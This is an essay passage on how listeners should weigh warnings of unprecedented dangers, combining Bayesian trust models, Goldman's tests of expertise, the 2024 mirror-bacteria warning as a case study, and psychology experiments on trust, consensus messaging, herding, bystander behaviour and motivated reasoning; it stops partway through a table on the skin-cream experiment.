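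The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised the simpler model. In it, a reliable speaker always reports the truth, while an unreliable speaker's statements have no connection with the truth. The listener doesn't know which kind of speaker she is hearing, so she needs three numbers to judge a claim: the claim's prior probability, h; her trust in the speaker, r, which is the probability that he is reliable; and the probability that an unreliable speaker would make the claim, a.

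Suppose a biologist tells an editor that a new laboratory technique could start a worldwide epidemic. The editor had put the chance of this at 1%, and she is 80% sure that the biologist is reliable. She thinks an unreliable biologist would be as likely as not to say it, so a is 50%. Now imagine 10,000 conversations like this one. The danger is real in 100 of them. In those, 80 reliable biologists give the warning, and so do 10 of the 20 unreliable ones. In the other 9,900 the danger is not real, and the reliable biologists say so, but 990 of the 1,980 unreliable ones give the warning. That makes 1,080 warnings, of which 90 are true, or about 8%. Only 80 of the 1,080 come from reliable biologists, so the editor's trust should fall to about 7%. The general formulas are:

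Belief after the report = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

Trust after the report = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

The editor should now think the danger eight times as likely as before, and she should also think the biologist is probably unreliable. If unreliable biologists would seldom say such a thing, so that a is only 5%, her belief and her trust both end near 45%. Other starting points give very different results:

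| Prior belief (h) | Trust before (r) | Chance an unreliable speaker says it (a) | Belief after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 50% | 8% | 7% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 45% | 44% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 67% | 66% |
| 1% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 80% | 50% | 79% | 71% |

### When a strange claim should discredit its speaker

In this model, trust falls if the claim is less probable than the chance that an unreliable speaker would make it (h is less than a), and rises if it is more probable. An improbable claim therefore does not always reduce trust. Suppose a listener has 80% trust in a friend, who says that ticket 417,306 has won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability is one in a million, but a friend who made up a number would also have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing that one. Trust stays at 80%, so the listener should be about 80% sure that the ticket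 won.

Unreliable people have predicted for centuries that the world will end soon. They are less likely to describe an unfamiliar mechanism in detail, or to give a warning that damages their own careers. So it is more useful to ask how often people give this kind of warning when it is false than how odd it sounds.

A speawho loses trust has less influence on what people believe next. At 80% trust, the biologist could raise the editor's belief in a later claim from 50% to 90%, but at 7% trust he could raise it only to about 54%. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people trust a speaker less after an unexpected claim, so a scientist who privately worries about a strange danger has a good reason to keep quiet. Listeners should therefore be careful about treating other scientists' silence as disagreement.

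They should also consider how the warning reached them. Newspapers report whichever specialist raises the alarm. Suppose each specialist in a field of 100 has a 20% chance of being unreliable, and unreliable ones give a particular false warning 5% of the time. The chance that at least one gives it is then about 63%. A reader who thought the danger had a 1% probability should therefore raise that only to about 1.6% on seeing a headline that "a scientist warns" of it. If the danger were real, about 81 of the 100 would say so in this model, so the reader needs to know what the others think and whether they have looked into the matter.

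A second speaker can make a large difference. In the editor's original case, a second biologist who is equally trustworthy and reaches the same view independently raises her belief from 8% to about 45%, and her trust in the first biologist recovers to 40%. A third such biologist would raise her belief to about 88%. But if the second biologist merely repeats the first, her belief stays at 8%.

The model is awkward to apply to unprecedented dangers because its reliable speaker knows the truth, while a competent and honest specialist may not know whether something that has never happened could happen. For such claims, r has to include the chance that anyone is in a position to know, which may be far below 80%. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts who judge under uncertainty do little better than novices and have much the same biases.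 That seems too pessimistic about questions of chemistry or immunology that people can test in a laboratory, but it is more plausible about the overall probability of a catastrophe.

### Distrust that reverses the message

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the biologist's warning never makes the editor less worried, however little she trusts him, because the worst speaker is only uninformative. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for worse speakers. In their model, reliability is a scale from always right to always wrong, and the listener revises where she places the speaker on it. Collins and colleagues call the bottom of the scale "anti-reliability". Their example is a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a wary customer takes as evidence that it is worse.

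If a listener expects an activist to be right only 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions, his warning should lower her belief in a danger from 10% to less than 5%. This is reasonable only if she has grounds to think that he tends to say the opposite of the truth, like a car dealer who knows which car is worse and makes money by hiding it. But an activist who warns about everything would warn whether or not the danger was real, so his warning should leave her belief at 10%. People who treat an alarmist's warning as a sign of safety mistake a speaker who provides no information for one who tends to say the opposite of the truth. This mistake can divide a group. Collins and colleagues report that simulated societies based on Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposed camps.

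### Goldman's five tests

Neither model includes a way for a listener to choose her initial level of trust. Goldman's five kinds of evidence can help her: the experts' arguments, agreement from others, credentials, interests and track records. But each kind is weaker when the event has never happened, and weaker still when people entered the field because they already feared the danger.

Novices usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from watching experts debate. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much poorer sign, since debaters and witnesses can rehearse them. On speculative dangers, even a real advantage in debate may mean little, because the people who fear the danger have often spent years preparing answers, while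 many of those who think it silly have never read the arguments. The worried side may then win most debates whether or not it is right, and no observation can yet settle the matter.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence if he thinks partly for himself, while agreement from a guru's blind followers adds none. Goldman shows that the listener should multiply her odds that a claim is true by the chance that the second expert would agree if it were true, divided by the chance that he would agree if it were false. If these chances are 90% and 60%, the editor's belief rises from 8% to 12%. Goldman adds that the second expert need not have worked alone. He may have heard the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws the first had missed, and found none. But if only people who already fear a danger study it, nearly all of them will agree that it is serious whether it is or not. A small group of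 dissenters who think independently can outweigh that majority.

Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, since established members of a field certify that a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in immunology is good evidence that its holder understands antibodies, but nobody has tested a method for estimating the chance of human extinction against results. If the founders of a new field all fear the same danger, their approval of a student may partly reflect that the student fears it too.

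Goldman is more concerned about biases that a whole discipline shares than about one expert's financial interests. Researchers who compete for funds may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders, and novices will find this hard to detect. Someone who chose her career because she feared a catastrophe may find it very hard to conclude that there was nothing to fear, even if she has no financial interest to declare. People who deny a danger can also have interests, if precautions would stop their research. Some speakers, such as the heads of AI companies, have interests on both sides.

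Track records are Goldman's best test of expertise because success at a hard task is unlikely to be luck. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands probably knows something. But someone who says every year that a catastrophe will not happen needs no skill to be right. If the risk is 1% a year, he has about a 90% chance of being right ten years in a row. Those who warn of the catastrophe have no successes to show either. Goldman allows that experts with proven records can vouch for people they have trained, so a good record in a related subject is some evidence of expertise.

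### Judging outside one's field

Speculative dangers often raise questions that span several fields. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses such questions in "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), which introduced the term. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made unfounded claims that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is very common, partly because experts do not notice when a question goes beyond what they know. He recommends more modesty and more collaboration between fields.

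An expert may deserve high trust on one step of an argument and low trust on the next. This applies equally to sceptics. A physicist who dismisses a warning about bacteria is judging a question outside their field as much as a physicist who gives one, and so is a well-read editor who feels able to overrule both.

Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople and suggests that they watch how experts behave. One of her warning signs is someone who keeps repeating a claim after critics have refuted it, without ever answering them. This check works even for a danger that has never happened, because the exchange between experts and their critics is public. It can expose cranks and paid advocates, but it helps much less when honest and competent people disagree.

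### The warning about mirror life

A recent warning from biologists about mirror bacteria shows how these tests work. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

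In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that immune systems might fail to stop such a bacterium because they recognise invaders partly by the handedness of their molecules. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species, and the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. They did not trust safeguards such as making the bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, because someone could later engineer the safeguard out.

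To most people this sounds like science fiction, so h is low. But a is also low for at least some of the scientists giving the warning, because they had wanted to build what they now warn about. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared a 2019 government grant to explore mirror-life technologies. Her colleague John Glass says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that he felt ill as he realised where his 20 years of work might lead. Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first. Scientists seldom condemn their own projects on weak grounds, and this is the best reason for an outsider to take the warning seriously. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who remained unconvinced would not have signed, and nobody has published a count of how many experts heard the argument and rejected it.

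The 38 signers did not all reach their judgments independently. Ornes traces how the worry spread. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. Glass recalls that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was in the room. That year Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looks for catastrophic risks, began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life and in 2022 approached the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who consulted ecologists and immunologists, and the group grew. Many of the signers therefore heard the same argument from people who already believed it, and the process began with an organisation that was looking for such dangers.

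But they were not blind followers either. Relman hoped someone would find a mistake, and from late 2023 the group asked experts to try to refute the idea. The immunologist Timothy Hand initially saw no problem, because mammals can make antibodies against molecules of any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect an invader with receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed. Goldman says this kind of critical checking adds evidence. The 38 signers therefore count as more than one independent voice but far fewer than 38, and an outsider can't tell how many. The count matters a great deal, because with the editor's original numbers one voice would raise her probability to 8% and three would raise it to 88%.

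Their credentials are unusually good. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. More importantly, it combined expertise in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology and plant science, the kind of collaboration Ballantyne recommends. Some of the public doubters know less about the relevant biology. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes, among others, a professor of materials science who called a working mirror bacterium "an enormous leap" from present knowledge. He studies handedness in materials, not in organisms, and he added that nobody knows how mirror bacteria would behave. Another respondent took the threat "not at all" seriously because no one has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to think the danger is distant, but it has no bearing on what would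 happen if someone succeeded.

Other critics know the subject more closely. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, opposes a broad halt to early research and calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) urges scientists to bridge their differences. The synthetic biologist Andy Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, although he wants more study. Some scientists point out that certain sugars on natural microbes already exist in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems can recognise both.

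The sharpest disagreement is over whether mirror organisms could find enough food in the wild. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a 2026 study arguing that they would need large supplies of mirror-image sugars and amino acids, which would make survival much harder. Adamala and colleagues argued in 2024 that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that many environments contain enough of these nutrients. A careful reader can see that the two claims conflict, but only a specialist could say which is right.

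Esvelt says that no one has made a serious attempt to refute the central claim. Whether that counts in its favour depends on how hard people have tried. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, compare two such arguments: that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and that a drug is safe because 50 studies found no side effects. The second is much better, because the studies would probably have found side effects if there were any. The mirror-life group's search for errors falls somewhere between. Many able people looked, but nobody can run the decisive experiment without making the organism. Scientists can safely test parts of the argument, however. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production, and some critics want more work of this sort.

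In *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone*, a blogger looked hard for sceptics. The most detailed sceptical piece the blogger found was by David Manheim, who had mostly given general reasons to doubt new existential threats. Manheim had raised his own estimate of the risk from effectively zero to around 10%.

Neither side has a conflict of interest close to that of a company testing its own drug. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), where Glass works, states in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that its staff received no funding for the research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the scientists set up to work on the problem. On the other side, a ban that extended to mirror molecules could hurt Zhu's laboratory. The track-record test is almost no help here. Chemists at Purdue University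 gave a brief warning about mirror organisms in 1992, but that doesn't count as a successful prediction.

By 2026 the warning had gained a lot of official support. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting in February 2025, and UNESCO had recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026 a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, *Mirror Life*, called for international "red lines" well before the technology exists. Again, an outsider should not simply count institutions or publications, because they can be connected. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked the National Academies in Washington to hold their workshop on the subject. Matthew Nicotra, who signed the original warning, also co-wrote two publications from the research organisation RAND: Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), *A U.S. Strategy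 to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, and Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. Because the teams overlap, these publications should not be counted as two more independent opinions.

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts thought making one would take another 10–30 years. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect a mirror organism. Detection would help, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread through the wild.

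An outsider can accept what the 38 scientists wrote and still think a catastrophe unlikely. They said that nobody should make mirror bacteria because it was plausible, not certain, that the bacteria would kill everyone. If there is a 20% chance that someone eventually makes mirror bacteria and a 10% chance that they would then cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is 2%. That is enough to justify giving up mirror bacteria, since the scientists argue that the benefits are small and that chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Mirror ribosomes, which would assemble mirror proteins, are a harder case. Adamala would stop short of making them, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Zhu thinks the gap is still very wide and that mirror ribosomes could produce valuable medicines. Banning them would sacrifice more potential benefits than banning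 mirror bacteria, so an outsider would need correspondingly more trust in Adamala's judgment to support it.

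## Experiments on trust in speakers and on other people's calm

The calculations about the editor and the biologist show how much trust a speaker ought to lose by making an odd claim. Psychologists have measured how people actually respond to speakers and to the calm of those around them. The experiments in this section used everyday claims, well-established science and a room filling with smoke, but none asked about a catastrophe that has never happened. The climate experiments come closest, but they mostly concern whether humans are warming the planet, on which nearly all climate scientists agree. Applying any of these results to speculative dangers is therefore an extrapolation.

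### Trust after an unexpected claim

Collins and colleagues wrote short texts on six topics, including coughs, horse races and nightclubs. In each text, a reliable or an unreliable speaker made an expected or an unexpected claim. For example, Michael was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and he recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations.

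In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. Reliable speakers raised the rating by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable speakers lowered it by 0.72. In the second experiment, 131 people rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading his claim. Expected claims raised the reliability rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12.

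The researchers then repeated both experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 79 people in each. Reliable speakers again made claims more convincing, by 2.23 points, and unreliable speakers made them less convincing, by 1.73 points. Expected claims again raised trust, by 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

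The claims themselves may explain the weaker result. Before hearing who had made them, the Mechanical Turk participants gave the "unexpected" claims an average of 4.31 out of 10, compared with 2.96 in the original experiment. If those ratings are treated as probabilities of 43% and 30%, the simpler model from the previous section predicts that trust in a speaker would fall from 50% to about 46% in the replication and to about 37% in the original. This assumes that an unreliable speaker has a 50% chance of making the claim.

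A third experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Participants imagined hearing Michael recommend something for a cough, and later hearing him say that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They rated only how convincing the second claim was, and rated it 0.64 points higher when the first claim had been expected. This is the best evidence that people adjust their trust without being asked to, because participants in the earlier experiments rated the same thing twice and could easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

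People also took an unreliable speaker's claim as a reason to believe the opposite, as Olsson and Angere's model allows. A drug addict who praises valium may well have an interest in it, but one who recommends hot drinks gives no reason to doubt them.

The participants in the first two experiments came largely from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, so they resemble highly educated non-specialists more than most samples do. But they had nothing at stake, and the claims were only mildly surprising. Most people would find a warning about the end of civilisation far less plausible than the claim about valium for a cough. If the same pattern holds, someone who gives such a warning should lose more trust, but Collins and colleagues did not test claims that extreme.

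### Experts on the wrong side

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), the law professor Dan Kahan and two colleagues, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, varied an expert's conclusion but not his credentials. They asked 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was planning to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns, and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Each author had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an extract in which the author described the danger as serious, and others read one in which he played it down.

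The researchers had also measured participants' values. "Hierarchical individualists" favour traditional authority and free markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective action. When the climate author wrote that humans were causing dangerous warming, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played the danger down, hierarchical individualists were more willing than egalitarian communitarians to accept him.

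Kahan and his colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Here, they would be protecting beliefs they share with their group. But some of the gap could arise without that motive. Suppose two readers each begin with 90% trust in the author, but one thinks there is a 10% chance that warming is dangerous and the other thinks the chance is 90%. In the simpler model, the author's warning should lower the first reader's trust to 64% and raise the second's to 94%. The experiment cannot show how much of the real gap came from prior beliefs and how much from wanting to keep them.

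Either way, the result makes it harder to count how many experts hold a view. Someone who regards scientists as experts only when she agrees with them will find that the experts agree with her. The same participants disagreed about what most scientists thought on these issues, and their answers divided according to their values.

Climate change, nuclear waste and guns were already political issues in the United States. Mirror bacteria so far are not, so a biologist who warns about them may not meet this kind of resistance. The biologist could still lose trust simply because the claim is unexpected.

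### Telling people that scientists agree

If people choose their experts to suit their beliefs, one remedy is to tell them what nearly all the experts think. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) tested this remedy on 10,527 people, recruited mainly through social media. About 68% had a university degree, which makes this one of the largest experiments on how educated people respond to scientific testimony. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group read an unrelated message.

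The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The last column shows the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the message would score higher than, with 50% meaning no effect.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Share of control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
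| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

So people readily corrected their idea of what scientists think but hardly changed their own views. One reason may be that the average participant already estimated the agreement at 85% before reading the message, and many presumably accepted climate change anyway. But earlier studies had similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, also found that a single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which the effects on personal attitudes were about a fifth as large as the effect on perceived consensus.

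The message did not backfire among people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right. They corrected their estimates more than others did, because their estimates had been further off. This counts against the pessimistic reading of Kahan's experiment that people reject any testimony that conflicts with their group's views. People may find it much easier to decide that one professor is not an expert than to decide that 97% of a profession are not.

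A third group also read that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis. This did not make people more worried or more supportive of action. Participants' estimates of that figure were already nearly right. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, because other studies have found that even a little visible dissent weakens messages about expert agreement. This is discouraging for anyone who warns of a speculative danger, since no such warning has even 88% agreement among experts.

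A newer study of climate messages also found small effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates meant to undermine it. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

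Some researchers have reported larger differences between countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that a consensus message raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. These results may be due to chance, since the study covered 63 countries and the most extreme results among that many would be far apart even if the message worked equally well everywhere. Većkalov and colleagues found no sign that the effect on policy support differed between the 27 countries they studied.

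Misinformation can also sway educated people. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a study in which misinformation made participants think fewer scientists agreed and weakened their support for action, although the sample was mostly liberal and highly educated.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of artificial intelligence. People may respond quite differently when scientists agree on a danger.

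### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

People may be persuaded by a warning and still not repeat it because they want to look loyal, kind or intelligent (social signalling). The economists Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled how people such as investment managers may ignore what they know and copy their peers to protect their reputation for competence.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other. Each is either able or not, but doesn't know which. An able manager has information that is usually right, while a manager who is not able has only noise. Employers later compare both decisions with what happened. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. If the two managers disagree, employers will therefore suspect that at least one of them is not able.

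The same reasoning applies to two newspaper editors who decide in turn whether to call a new virus dangerous. Suppose that half of all editors are able, that able editors always agree with one another and are right 80% of the time, and that the rest are guessing. If colleagues assume that both editors say what they think, they should judge the second editor as follows:

| Second editor's decision | Chance she is able, if she was right | Chance she is able, if she was wrong |
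|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first editor | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first editor | 53% | 13% |

Her reputation suffers little if she and the first editor are both wrong, but it is ruined if she alone is wrong. To protect it, she should disagree only if she is at least 88% sure that the first editor is wrong. If the danger is so far off that nobody will find out who was right, her colleagues can judge her only by whether she agreed. They would then estimate a 60% chance that she is competent if she agreed, and a 33% chance if she disagreed.

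The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". With the numbers above he is slightly wrong, because an editor who is right alone ends at 53% and one who is wrong in company ends at 46%. But if able editors are right only 60% of the time, those figures become 40% and 57%, and Keynes is correct. Even able people often misjudge events that nobody has seen before, so his remark may apply especially to speculative dangers.

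Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the model, showed that people can herd even if able people do not make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone starts out 60% sure that the virus is harmless, and the first editor calls it harmless. The second editor has equally strong private evidence that it is dangerous. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so she is still 60% sure, and calling the virus dangerous would probably make her look incompetent. She therefore calls it harmless, although a 40% chance of a dangerous virus is news. Someone who cares only about being right will never warn of a catastrophe that has a 5% chance, even if the warning is well worth giving.

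Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish reputational herding from "statistical herding", in which people copy others because they think the others know something. The two can look identical from the outside. Studies have found that financial analysts' errors are correlated, as reputational herding would predict, but analysts who read the same reports would also make similar errors. The model has not been tested on warnings of catastrophe. It also leaves out rewards for dissent, such as the attention a journalist may get for an alarming story.

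### The smoke-filled room

People also use others' behaviour to decide whether there is any danger. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about urban life and asked them to fill in a questionnaire first. While they wrote, smoke began to enter the waiting room through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror for up to six minutes to see who would report it.

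Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Another ten each sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. In eight other groups, all three students were unaware that the smoke was staged, and someone reported it in only three groups (38%). If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone should have reported it in about 98% of the groups.

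The students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had not thought there was a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas". Because they had explained the danger away, the experiment is more relevant to how people receive warnings than it would be if they had recognised a fire and done nothing.

FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, describes two explanations that Latané and Darley gave for such behaviour. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person expects someone else to act. The other is social inhibition, in which people who are unsure what is happening take their cue from others who do nothing. *Bystander Apathy*, a forum post about the experiment, also lists diffusion of responsibility as one of two main causes. Because of it, an editor might believe a warning and still not investigate.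 Social inhibition could keep her from believing the warning at all, if she takes her colleagues' calm as a sign that they have looked into it.

The experiment had only eight groups, so the true rate of reporting could be anywhere from about 9% to 75%. But later experiments support the general effect. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants in *The Bystander-Effect*, and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was moderate on average and smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these sooner.

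Recordings of real conflicts are more encouraging. For *Would I Be Helped?*, Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. These findings are compatible with Latané and Darley's work, although an episode of the podcast Skeptoid suggests that they overturn it. If a lone bystander would help 60% of the time, and each of five bystanders only 37% of the time, the victim would still have a 90% chance of getting help from at least one of the five.

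A street fight is also easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent could be harmless. Warnings of unprecedented dangers are more like the smoke, or even less clear, since there may be nothing to see. Other people's calm therefore plausibly has a strong influence on how educated people receive such warnings. But the students had six minutes and could not look anything up, whereas an editor has weeks to read about a warning and can ask specialists.

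### Private worry about the climate

Other people's calm is especially misleading when they are hiding their own concern. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group are privately worried, but each wrongly thinks the others are not. To detect this, researchers have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think.

In *Americans Experience a False Social Reality by Underestimating Popular Climate Policy Support by Nearly Half*, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public support for major climate policies. Participants guessed that 37–43% of Americans supported the policies, but actual support was 66–80%. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap worldwide when they surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*.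 About 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but on average, participants guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would.

Some of this gap may have more mundane causes. People who have no idea how others feel tend to guess close to 50%, which is too low when the true figure is 69%. But this does not explain why the average guesses were below 50%. Participants may also have exaggerated their own willingness to pay, since saying yes in a survey did not commit them to paying. In that case, their guesses about other people would be closer to the truth than they appear.

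Education and political experience do not seem to prevent the error. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019), Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley surveyed political and intellectual elites as well as ordinary citizens, and found that every group underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. In an experiment, participants supported climate policies more after learning what others really thought.

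In *Climate of Silence* (2016), Nathan Geiger and Janet Swim found that students who were worried about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly believed that other students were not worried. This was apparently because they expected to seem less competent. Their silence would have made other students more likely to make the same mistake.

Climate change was a familiar subject by the time of these surveys, and most respondents already had some concern to hide. If the staff of an office seem calm about mirror bacteria, there may be no secret worriers among them, because few of them have heard of mirror bacteria. To find out, someone would have to ask them privately how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are.

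## Whether education makes reasoning more partisan

Fear of what colleagues will think can stop people from voicing a worry, and it may also affect whether they feel the worry at all. In a form of motivated reasoning called identity-protective cognition, people weigh evidence in ways that protect beliefs that mark them as members of a group. Dan Kahan, the law professor who tested how people decide who counts as an expert, argues that the most capable people do this most, because they are best at finding support for their group's view and explaining away evidence against it. If he is right, highly educated people may be especially poor judges of any danger that has become a political issue.

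Kahan argues that a person risks more by disagreeing with colleagues about climate change than by being wrong about it. Colleagues may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither person's opinion has any noticeable effect on the climate, although everyone suffers if a whole society misjudges the danger. The usual alternative explanation is that people reject what scientists tell them because they don't understand it. If so, people who know more science should worry more about climate change, and their politics should affect their views less.

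### Wider divisions among the better informed

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested these predictions on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

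People who knew more science were slightly less worried about climate change (a correlation of −0.05), and so were people who were better with numbers (−0.09). The researchers also sorted people by their values, as in Kahan's experiment on experts, and values mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, while hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. When the researchers combined science knowledge and numeracy into one score, egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were a little more worried (0.08), and hierarchical individualists with higher scores were a little less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores, and the same was true for nuclear power.

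These correlations are very small. A correlation of −0.12 means the score accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in hierarchical individualists' concern. The survey is good evidence that knowledge does not close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge widens it meaningfully. Kahan and his colleagues called their own interpretation provisional and wanted experiments to test it.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined education directly in a large national survey of Americans. Liberals and conservatives with more general education were further apart on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution. The gap on climate change grew with science education and science literacy, but not clearly with general education. Only 141 people had answered all the relevant climate questions, so the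 climate result is fragile. The researchers found no such pattern for nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

Motivated reasoning is only one possible explanation. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that the gap also widens among people who merely think they know a lot of science, which suggests overconfidence. An educated person may hold the same opinion as her neighbour for the same reasons but be surer of it. Political experience does not seem to protect people from partisanship either. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research in which government officials held more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens but followed their party's line more closely on some issues.

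### The skin-cream problem

Surveys cannot show how people arrived at their opinions, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a problem with a correct answer. Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and had to decide whether the people who used it were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. One version had these results:

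| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

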